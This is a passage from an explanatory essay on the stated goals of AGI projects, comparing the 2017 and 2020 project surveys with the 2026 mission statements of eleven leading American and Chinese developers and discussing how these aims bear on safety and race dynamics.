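# The goals of AGI projects (ethical, commercial and military) and their effect on safety and conflict

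## What counts as an AGI project, and how can its goal be known?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, usually at about human level or above. Companies, universities and a few government institutes have set out to build it for different reasons. Some say AGI will help to cure diseases and end poverty. Some want to understand how minds work, or to be the people who build one. Some want to make money, though few say so, and a handful hope to create something better than humans. States may want AGI to gain power over other states.

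A project's reasons for building AGI matter because the people who build it will have a large say in what it does, how carefully they test it and who benefits. These reasons also affect relations between projects. A team may accept coming second if it trusts its rival's intentions, but if it expects the rival to misuse AGI, it has a motive to finish first, and so to spend less time on testing. Studying these effects requires knowing a project's goal, which is difficult because most of the evidence is what projects say about themselves.

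### What AGI means, and who is building it

AGI has no agreed definition. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) define it in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* as AI that matches or beats human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they concede that this is vague. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has also used a looser definition, AI that is generally smarter than humans.

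*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out other definitions in use. One requires a system to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another, from the psychology of intelligence, divides general ability into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human test batteries to measure an AI on each. A third requires autonomy, meaning that the system forms and pursues complex goals without a human specifying the method. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. It could score well on reasoning and memory yet be unable to do most jobs, or do most jobs on instruction without having goals of its own. According to the same work, much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. Some of the disagreement about who is building it does too.

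Generality is also different from skill. An AI can be general without being very sophisticated, as Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a census of projects that supplies much of the data on goals. They contrast general AI with narrow AI such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could do almost nothing else. In practice, most people who talk about AGI presume it will be highly capable.

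Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A common proposal is that it might arise from a "seed" AI that improves its own design repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next. Companies have begun to name superintelligence as their target. OpenAI's mission is about AGI, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described it as a "superintelligence research company" before anything else. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites this remark as evidence that OpenAI's ambition goes beyond AGI. A project can therefore change what it is trying to build without changing its mission statement.

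An AGI project is an organisation or team that says it is building AGI or superintelligence, or does research aimed at it. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Today the two groups overlap heavily. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulation, notes that several frontier developers describe their goal as building AGI. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, founders set up DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI specifically to build AGI, and Meta and Microsoft later took a similar path. But neither definition requires this overlap. A lone programmer with a code repository can run an AGI project, and several did in 2020.

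It can be unclear whether even famous companies count as AGI projects. Schuett and colleagues define "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, but also include Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research, such as training very large models. They name Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the companies that have stated the goal. However, in a later list of companies in *Who's Involved?*, Aguirre notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, prefers "powerful AI", and had not explicitly said that he wants to build AGI. Aguirre keeps Anthropic on the list because many people would agree that what Amodei describes amounts to AGI. That seems right, but it depends on treating "powerful AI" as another name for AGI, and a stricter reader would have left Anthropic out.

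The opposite mistake is to take the term "AGI" at face value. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues set aside 39 ventures, mostly small companies, that advertised a focus on AGI or something like it but showed little or no sign of working on it. They suspected that some were using the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that AGI works like other technological buzzwords, which spread quickly, build consensus and set expansive and often vague goals. Vague goals are hard to fail at, which is a reason to be cautious about anything a project says it will do with AGI.

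### Stated goals, conduct and the goals of the AI

An AGI project's "goal" can mean three things. The stated goal is what the project publicly says its AGI is for. The project's conduct may suggest a different goal, based on what it spends money on, whom it sells to, and what it gives up when two aims conflict. The AI will also have its own goals, which include those its developers program or train into it and perhaps others that nobody intended.

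A company's stated goal, its working priorities and the goals it trains into its AI can all differ without anyone lying. The company might say that AGI should benefit all of humanity, organise its work around revenue because research is expensive, and train its AI to do what the paying customer asks. An outsider who knows one of these goals can infer little about the others. For example, a company whose AI follows instructions perfectly could still care mostly about revenue, and even pure motives would not guarantee that the AI ends up with the goals its makers chose.

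The evidence for each also differs. Anyone can read a mission statement, but a project can write one with very little effort. Conduct is harder to fake, though it is often ambiguous. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US congressional hearings on AI, argues that AI "labs" are closely tied to large technology companies and often exist to support product development more than scientific research. This inference from conduct is evidence against a company's claim to be purely a research institute. It is much weaker evidence against a company's claim that it sells products to pay for research, because the company would develop the same products under either goal.

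Fitzgerald and colleagues classified AGI projects by their stated goals, which they define as what a project aims to accomplish with its AGI, the goals it intends to program the AGI to pursue, or both. This definition puts two different kinds of goal in the same category. For example, they classified LIDA, a cognitive-modelling project at the University of Memphis, as seeking knowledge because its website is mainly about how minds work. They also classified it as humanitarian because of a paper which argues that robots need ethics to keep their actions beneficial to humans. That argument is about how a robot should behave, and is not obviously the project's reason for building one.

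### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find every active AGI project and describe its aims. Earlier surveys had dealt with technical design. According to a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, Seth Baum drew on 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the field's main conference, two online lists, keyword searches and his own knowledge. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, Baum repeated the survey with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, adding Crunchbase (a database of companies), the code-hosting site GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

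Much of that growth came from better searching. Using the new information, the three researchers showed that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, 25 more than Baum had found. If they had used only his methods in 2020, they would have found 13 new projects instead of 39.

For every project, the researchers first decided whether it was active, meaning that it had published something visible, such as a paper, a blog post or a website update, within the previous three years. (A project that disbanded in 2019 therefore still counts as active in 2020.) They then read the public information they could find about the project and coded it by hand, which means sorting the text into categories. They coded seven attributes: type of institution, open-source code, military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size.

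The researchers identified a project's goals only from explicit statements, not from the surrounding context, so they did not take a project's being a company as evidence that it sought profit. The statements had to come from the project or its team, preferably its leaders, and not from a parent organisation. One project could fall into several categories. The table gives the six categories, the leftover group, and the number of projects in each. The first column of figures covers the 45 projects that Baum originally found, the second covers all 70 that the researchers later knew to have been active in 2017, and the third covers the 72 active in 2020. All three use the 2020 coding rules.

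| Stated goal | What it covers | 2017, first count (45) | 2017, revised (70) | 2020 (72) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian | Benefit to humanity as a whole, including work on problems such as poverty and disease | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | AGI as an intellectual achievement, or as a way to pursue knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | Benefit to advanced biological or machine beings, possibly including the AGI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
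| Profit | Money for the people who build it | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | Benefit to natural ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | Benefit to nonhuman animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | Too little evidence to decide | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The columns add up to more than the number of projects because some projects stated several goals. In 2020, 16 projects stated two goals. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, stated three, including animal welfare, because a simulated brain could replace some animal experiments. Two projects stated four. One was SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI programs that seeks benefits "for all people, and for all life". The other was Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, a small Irish venture.

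Humanitarian goals lead in 2020, with just over half of all projects and 70% of those that stated any goal. Intellectualist goals led in Baum's original 2017 set, but once the researchers added the projects he had missed, humanitarian goals already led that year, by 33 to 28 (middle column). The change in ranking therefore does not reflect a shift in the field between 2017 and 2020. Baum had found a disproportionate number of university projects through academic journals and conference proceedings. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 29 were private companies, which tend to state humanitarian goals. Of the 45 corporate projects in 2020, 26 did so, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals.

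### What the coding looks like up close

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, shows how the classification of a project's goal can depend on a single phrase. Its website promised technology for "widespread public benefit and scientific discovery". Elsewhere its researchers wrote that AI would be "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges", and gave climate change and healthcare as examples. Healthcare is clearly a humanitarian goal, but a person might want to stop climate change for the sake of people, ecosystems, or both. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified DeepMind's goal as humanitarian because of the phrase "helping humanity", but they granted that DeepMind might have meant something ecocentric.

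How to classify DeepMind's goal is also open to dispute. The coders recorded only a humanitarian goal, but "scientific discovery" sounds intellectualist, and so does the first half of DeepMind's often-quoted mission, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. A coder who read either phrase that way would have classified one of the four largest projects in the dataset differently.

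The coding of profit goals looks less consistent. The coders marked AGi3, a Los Angeles company, as profit-seeking because it wrote of "developing and commercializing" AGI. They did the same for Curious AI in Finland, which told customers on its website that its software would save them money and open up new business. But they marked Cognitive Science & Solutions as unspecified, although it promoted the many ways it could monetise its technology on its business opportunities page. They classed Graphen, which sold "enterprise-ready" products, as humanitarian because its website mentioned using AI to make an impact in real life. They also classed Prome as humanitarian, a small company whose founder had written in a blog post that "we want to push humanity forward".

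In these cases, a vague good intention was usually enough to classify a project as humanitarian, while a sales pitch was usually not enough to classify it as profit-seeking, which makes the field look better than it otherwise would. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that many projects do not state their goals prominently or in philosophically neat terms, and they advise readers to treat the figures on goals more loosely than those on any other attribute. They published their reasons for each decision, so anyone can go through the entries and disagree.

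### What the method misses

Only three projects stated a profit goal (AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions), although 45 of the 72 were at for-profit corporations. Some of the other 42 may also have been interested in money. The rule against using context guaranteed a low count, and Fitzgerald and colleagues say the true number may be larger. But a company can sell AGI as a means to some other end, and three corporate projects (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) expressly rejected profit as a goal. If one takes those three at their word, anywhere from 3 to 42 of the corporate projects had a profit goal, and mission statements will not narrow that range.

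No project stated military advantage as its goal, and none stated the personal benefit of its builders. Both motives appear in the theoretical literature on AGI, so the researchers were looking out for them. But these are the motives that a project would have most reason to keep quiet about, and a method that reads only public statements cannot tell an absent motive from a hidden one. (Nine projects did have some military connection, mostly through research funding.)

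The counts also don't reflect size. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. Four had about 50 or more, and the largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest. Drayker, which seems to have consisted of one man in Brazil, adds as much to the humanitarian total as DeepMind does. The figure "38 of 72 projects" therefore reflects how people who say they are building AGI describe their purpose, and is little guide to where the money and talent were going.

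Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. As a result, Google Brain, then Google's other big AI group, was counted among the narrow-AI efforts, and the dataset was full of cognitive architectures and brain simulations. The decision was reasonable in 2020, but it now looks like the largest omission because today's frontier models are products of deep learning. The researchers wrote that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the landscape would look substantially different from the one they had drawn.

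Smaller gaps also suggest an undercount. The researchers searched only in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so about as many may have been missed in 2020. For these reasons, they call 72 a lower bound.

### The hopeful reading of 2020, and what came after

In the first survey, Baum saw a "loose consensus" among projects to aim for some mixture of benefiting humanity and advancing knowledge. In 2020 he and his co-authors suggested that, given such a consensus, a dangerous race to build AGI might be avoidable. Theorists had argued that projects take more risks when each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's. If most of the larger projects want to benefit humanity, that preference should be weaker, and they should feel less urge to compete.

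Fitzgerald and colleagues also pointed to people and institutions that linked projects. DeepMind and OpenAI were collaborating on safety research. Marcus Hutter, who led AIXI, a theoretical AGI project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind. Ben Goertzel ran both SingularityNET and the open-source project OpenCog, one of which used the other's technology. These links suggested to them that the community was at least partly working towards common goals, whereas much of the literature had assumed that projects were competitors.

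The researchers held that belief tentatively in 2020, and some of their own data counted against it. The newly found projects had fewer ties to others than the ones Baum had known about, and most did not publish their code, which the researchers thought could signal a more competitive field. They also admitted that the humanitarian label might hide real disagreement, with one project seeking prosperity and another freedom or happiness. Beyond what they argued, a shared goal of benefiting humanity could itself give two teams a reason to hurry, if each believes that only its own people can be trusted to achieve it.

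Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts on what AGI developers should do about safety and governance, but did not classify projects by goal. The closest thing to an update is Aguirre's *Who's Involved?*, an informal list that dates from early 2025, judging by the models it mentions. It names nine companies based on public statements or their answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence. Aguirre quotes or paraphrases their leaders' statements about AGI, but does not sort the companies by goal or try to cover universities or small ventures.

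Even so, Aguirre's list shows how much the field has changed since the surveys. Of the companies on it, only OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook, with a project called CommAI) appear among the 72 projects in the 2020 survey. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence did not yet exist. Alibaba did, but Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project there and found none. By the time of Aguirre's list, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was expressing confidence that the company's methods would bring it closer to AGI.

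## What do today's leading developers say AGI is for?

Eleven companies stand out among the AGI projects of 2026. Seven are American or have American owners: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The other four are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Most of them say they are building advanced AI to benefit people in general, but they have different systems in mind and disagree about who should control them.

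### OpenAI's mission and its rewordings

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". It has reworded this mission several times. As a US non-profit, it had to describe its mission in a yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it wanted to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly.

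OpenAI dropped the promise to share its plans in 2018. In 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and now aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making the aim AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This removed the references to safety, even distribution and freedom from financial return.

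Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022, although earlier versions did mention safe AI technology. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that the word had been in every earlier filing. The short sentence left by the deletion follows the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which makes separate commitments about safety, so the deletion is weaker evidence than it first appears that OpenAI changed its mind about safety. But OpenAI did remove safety from a statement that had legal weight, with no obvious need to.

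OpenAI has explained its purpose at greater length elsewhere. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles on 26 April:

- Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power in a few hands. Everyone should have access to AI, and democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, so that AI labs do not make them alone.
- Empowerment: people should be able to use AI for their own goals, with as much freedom as OpenAI can reasonably allow. Where harms are uncertain, OpenAI will start cautiously and relax its limits as evidence comes in.
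- Universal prosperity: everyone should be able to have an excellent life. This will take cheap AI, a great deal of new infrastructure and perhaps new economic models from governments.
- Resilience: OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on risks that no lab can handle alone, such as AI that makes it easier to create a pathogen.
- Adaptability: OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will be open about when and why it does so.

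(In a condensed version for its public-policy work, OpenAI shortens the third principle to "Prosperity", but still wants everyone to have an excellent life.)

The principles can conflict. Altman writes, for example, that OpenAI may at times have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. He also writes that a belief in universal prosperity is behind business decisions he admits look "weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small. The Decoder, a news site about AI, interprets the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions and probably also as an indirect reply to criticism of the company's deal with the Pentagon. Altman's explanation may be sincere, but building data centres around the world is not evidence of that belief, because a company that only wanted a larger market would do the same.

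A more specific plan from June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), lists three current goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They say they need this help because alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, is a hard research problem.

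The first and third goals would benefit different people, at least at first. An automated researcher would work for OpenAI and speed up the company's progress. The public would get a personal AGI later, in whatever form OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI could therefore achieve the first goal but fall well short of the third, which would give it more of the concentrated power that Altman says he wants to prevent.

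In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, state their "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in charge of the future. They treat this as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. In June, Altman and Pachocki had written that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

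The OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's non-profit side, has the same mission statement as the company that sells AI, but it does quite different work. It funds health data, and its first three programmes cover life sciences and curing diseases, resilience to the risks of AI, and support for civil society.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company's account of its purpose, does not use the term AGI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, in its case the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It promises "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems, which describes how an AI should behave but not what people should use it for. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells job applicants that its staff are working to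 make sure "powerful AI goes well for everyone".

Anthropic's emphasis on things going well dates from its early years. Its 2023 statement on safety said its founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". In Anthropic's view, powerful AI is coming anyway, and the company exists to improve the outcome. It also hopes to influence its rivals through a "race to the top" in which developers compete to make the safest systems. OpenAI's mission can be read the same way, since a company can want to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity without wanting AGI sooner. But OpenAI's recent plans are mostly about the benefits it expects from AGI.

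The best source on Anthropic's hopes for powerful AI is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggests it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Such a system would be closer to OpenAI's automated researcher than to a personal assistant.

Google DeepMind uses the term AGI, and says that AI, and ultimately AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. It gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This is more plainly humanitarian than the old slogan about solving intelligence, and "responsibly" is now part of the mission itself. The company still has a scientific aim as well. In a message to job applicants, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, speaks of research and products that improve billions of lives, "transform industries and advance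 science".

DeepMind has also done more towards its scientific aim than most developers. It built AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and it has used AI to forecast weather and to control the plasma in nuclear fusion reactors. These systems are good evidence that DeepMind values AI as a tool for discovery, but most of them are specialised, so they do not show that discovery requires general AI.

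### Superintelligence for each person

Microsoft is a newcomer to pursuing AGI under its own name. According to Fortune (2025), its partnership with OpenAI had barred it from doing AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Once a new deal lifted these limits, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes the team's goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and says he rejects "narratives about a race to AGI".

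Suleyman promises three applications. The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help with learning, work and everyday burdens. The second is "medical superintelligence", which would make expert diagnosis available everywhere. He points to a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20%. The third is plentiful clean energy. AI would help design batteries and materials, and perhaps help make fusion power work.

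These systems would have limited autonomy, and many would specialise in one domain, which Suleyman thinks would make them easier to control. But a system that excelled at medical diagnosis and could do little else would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, so Microsoft could deliver much of what Suleyman describes without building one.

Microsoft has kept to the humanist theme since. Suleyman describes the mission as building "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control", and Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that the company built its September code for its models around the idea that "people matter more than AI". But the intended beneficiaries have broadened. On its 2026 home page, Microsoft AI says its models empower "people and organizations" and displays endorsements from the advertising group WPP and the food company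 Land O'Lakes.

Meta puts even more emphasis on the individual. In an internal memo from June 2025, obtained by Fortune (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone". He also promised to do what it takes for Meta "to lead the way". In a letter published a month later, he said he wanted people to direct superintelligence towards "what they value in their own lives", and contrasted this with rivals' plans for centralised automation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

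Zuckerberg made his next major statement on 10 August 2026, in a letter titled "The Future is for Everyone". According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he argued that spreading superintelligence widely would guard against concentrated power. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted "everyone will soon have invention superpowers", with PhD-level tutoring and tools for starting a business. Critics called the letter fantastical.

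Over the same period Zuckerberg's emphasis shifted on open source, meaning the release of a model's key components so that others can examine, change and build on it. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In August 2026 he argued in favour of open source and announced an open model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. The two positions are compatible, since his earlier caution was about the risks of superintelligence and a model that small poses much smaller risks. A decision about whether to release its most powerful system would be a harder test of what Meta means by "everyone".

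### Understanding the universe, and safety as the goal

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". The company later described its work as building AI to accelerate human scientific discovery. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and announced a combined mission to understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Like its competitors, xAI also sells an AI assistant, Grok.

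Safe Superintelligence has a narrower aim. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their opening statement, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The statement contains very little about what people will do with the superintelligence.

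Sutskever later said more in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. He also saw a problem with the idea, because AIs might one day far outnumber people, who would then be a small fraction of the beings such a system cared about.

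### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, has the motto "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang called AGI the company's destination and gave curiosity about what AI can do as a reason for the work. He has also said that China should contribute to basic innovation after years of building on other countries' discoveries. This is his own view, separate from the Chinese government's aims for AI.

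Moonshot AI, another start-up founded in 2023, says it is "seeking the optimal conversion from energy to intelligence". This is a technical target that could serve almost any purpose. The company's founder, Yang Zhilin, has talked about AGI as an open-ended climb and borrowed the physicist David Deutsch's idea that knowledge can grow without limit.

Z.ai has changed its wording in the same direction as DeepMind. The company grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019, and its early slogan was about making machines think like humans. It now says it is dedicated to "inspiring the development of AGI to benefit humanity", which is similar to OpenAI's wording.

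Of the four, Alibaba has the most detailed forecast. At its cloud-computing conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu said AGI was certain to arrive and was only a first step towards artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. He said AGI would free people from most routine work, and superintelligence might then cure diseases, solve energy problems and make interstellar travel possible. That February, he had told investors that AGI was Alibaba's primary goal and could give rise to the largest industry in the world, since wages for mental and physical work make up about half of global output.

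### Sorting the aims

The table applies four of the categories from the 2020 survey to these eleven companies. As in the survey, only explicit statements count, and a project can fall into more than one category.

| Developer | Stated aim | Who is meant to benefit | What it promises | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" (April 2026) | Everyone | An automated AI researcher; a personal AGI for each person | Humanitarian |
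| Anthropic | "make sure powerful AI goes well for everyone" (undated) | Humanity, over the long term | Reliable and steerable AI | Humanitarian |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (undated) | Billions of people; science | General AI and tools for discovery | Humanitarian, intellectualist |
| Microsoft AI | "keep humans in control" (undated); "humanist superintelligence" (November 2025) | People and organisations | Companions, medical AI, help with clean energy | Humanitarian |
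| Meta | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" (July 2025) | Individuals | A superintelligence for each person | Humanitarian |
| xAI | understand "the true nature of the universe" (July 2023) | People who want to know, and perhaps consciousness in general | AI for scientific discovery | Intellectualist |
| Safe Superintelligence | "a safe superintelligence" (June 2024) | Perhaps all sentient life | A single superintelligent system | Transhumanist |
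| DeepSeek | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" (undated) | Not stated | AGI | Intellectualist |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence (September 2025) | Humanity; Alibaba | Self-improving AI and the cloud services to run it | Humanitarian, profit |
| Moonshot AI | "the optimal conversion from energy to intelligence" (undated) | Not stated | AGI | Intellectualist |
| Z.ai | "AGI to benefit humanity" (undated) | Humanity | AGI | Humanitarian |

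Several of these decisions are open to argument. The xAI decision matters most, because Musk has claimed that the company's goal would also protect people. When he launched xAI, he argued that a maximally curious AI would want humanity to survive, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. If he is right, people would benefit only as a side effect of being interesting, and a curious AI might find them just as interesting in captivity or in an experiment. xAI's stated goal is intellectualist rather than humanitarian because it puts knowledge first, whereas a humanitarian goal would treat knowledge as one way to improve people's welfare.

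The same distinction separates DeepMind from OpenAI. Altman and Pachocki want faster scientific progress as a means to a richer economy, which they hope will benefit everyone, so for them science serves a humanitarian goal. Hassabis lists advancing science alongside improving lives, as a goal in its own right. The 2020 coders gave DeepMind only the humanitarian label, and someone who reads "advance science" as a promise of cures and better batteries would still choose that label alone. Microsoft is easier to classify, because Suleyman says superintelligence should not be "a mountain for its own sake".

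Neither DeepSeek's nor Moonshot's motto names a beneficiary. A strict coder could classify both companies' goals as unspecified, but DeepSeek presents AGI as a mystery to solve, which is close to the survey's definition of an intellectualist goal. Moonshot's classification is less certain and depends on Yang's interviews.

Safe Superintelligence's classification has the weakest support in the table. Based on its founding statement alone, its goal would be listed as unspecified. The transhumanist label comes from one interview, in which Sutskever was thinking aloud about what a superintelligence should value. The label applies because the survey's definition of a goal includes what a project intends its AI to pursue, and because Sutskever would include machines among the beings that matter. He would also include animals, so the survey's animal-welfare category might apply too. Musk's "light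 of consciousness" is more ambiguous, since it leaves open whose consciousness would reach the stars. Suleyman takes the opposite view from Sutskever and wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain".

Alibaba is the only one of the eleven developers with a profit label, which is based on Wu's remarks to investors about the industry that AGI would create. This is consistent with how the 2020 coders assigned labels. It does not show that the other ten are less interested in money, because a chief executive answering to shareholders, as Wu was, has good reason to talk about the size of the market, while a company writing for the public has reason to talk about humanity.

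### What has changed since 2020

Universities ran 15 of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey. They run none of today's eleven, though Z.ai came out of a university project. At least five of the eleven started after the survey. The small ventures and hobbyists who made up much of the survey may still be working, but they train nothing comparable to the large companies' models.

Curiosity is still a reason for building AGI. In 2020 the projects it motivated were typically university groups that wanted to model the mind. Now they are typically companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, whose founders were already rich when they started them and can choose their own reasons for spending their money. These companies have far more computing power than a university group, so it matters more what their founders are curious about.

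Humanitarian goals are still the most common. Seven of the eleven projects in the table state one, compared with 38 of 72 in the 2020 survey, but the comparison means little because the survey counted every project it could find and the table covers only prominent ones. The content of the goals has changed more than their frequency. In 2020, humanitarian projects mostly talked about shared problems such as poverty and disease. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft still do, but they also promise everyone a personal AGI, a personal superintelligence or a companion. These promises make the humanitarian goal harder to distinguish from a commercial one, since everyone on Earth would be both a beneficiary and a user.

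OpenAI and Microsoft now also say that keeping people in charge is one purpose of their AI. This would have made little sense as a selling point in 2020, because no system was capable enough for loss of control to be a pressing worry.

### Where the same words mean different things

OpenAI and Meta are most alike in promising wide access. Both say they want to avoid concentrated power by giving AI to everyone. OpenAI mainly offers access to a service, which it runs on its own computers and can change, restrict or withdraw. Meta's open models give users more control, because anyone who has downloaded one can alter it and keep using it whatever Meta later decides. People can also use that control to remove a model's safeguards. Giving people their own copy of a model distributes power more than giving them an account does. But neither gives them much say over what the next model will be like,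 which Altman's first principle would require.

Curing disease is almost as popular a goal, and it is compatible with nearly every plan. Microsoft proposes specialised diagnostic systems. DeepMind has built tools that biologists use in their research. The OpenAI Foundation funds health programmes. Amodei expects a general system to do much of the research itself, and Wu leaves the cures to superintelligence. These plans carry very different risks. The prospect of cures is a reason to build AGI only if general systems would find cures that specialised ones would miss, or find them much sooner. Amodei argues that they would, because he expects AI to run the whole research process, including designing experiments and inventing new methods.

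Developers who want AI to empower individuals differ on who should decide what is good for a user. Zuckerberg would leave this to users, who would direct superintelligence towards whatever they value. Altman largely agrees, but OpenAI will set limits to prevent harm, including gradual harm to society. Suleyman wants a companion willing to "push back in your best interests", which must therefore form its own view of what those interests are. All three would say they are empowering people, but they would build noticeably different products for a user who wanted, for example, to spend every evening talking to the AI instead of to friends.

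Developers differ most in how they use the words "democratic" and "democracies". For OpenAI, democratization means spreading access to AI and making important decisions about it through democratic processes. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) adds that democracies "will play an essential role" in broadening opportunity and reducing risk, which refers to a group of countries rather than a way of making decisions. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei went further and proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries key resources such as advanced chips, and then offer the benefits to countries that join it. He believes this would be best for humanity in the long run, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to entrench themselves. Z.ai, a Chinese company, also wants AGI to benefit humanity, but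 Amodei's plan would work by keeping companies like it behind.

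## Which ethical views lie behind these aims?

A mission statement gives a conclusion without the reasoning, so it can hide a disagreement like the one between Amodei and Z.ai. Philosophers and AI researchers have explained more of the reasoning, and they disagree about whose interests count, whether anything matters besides human welfare, and who may take risks on other people's behalf.

### Benefits for everyone now alive

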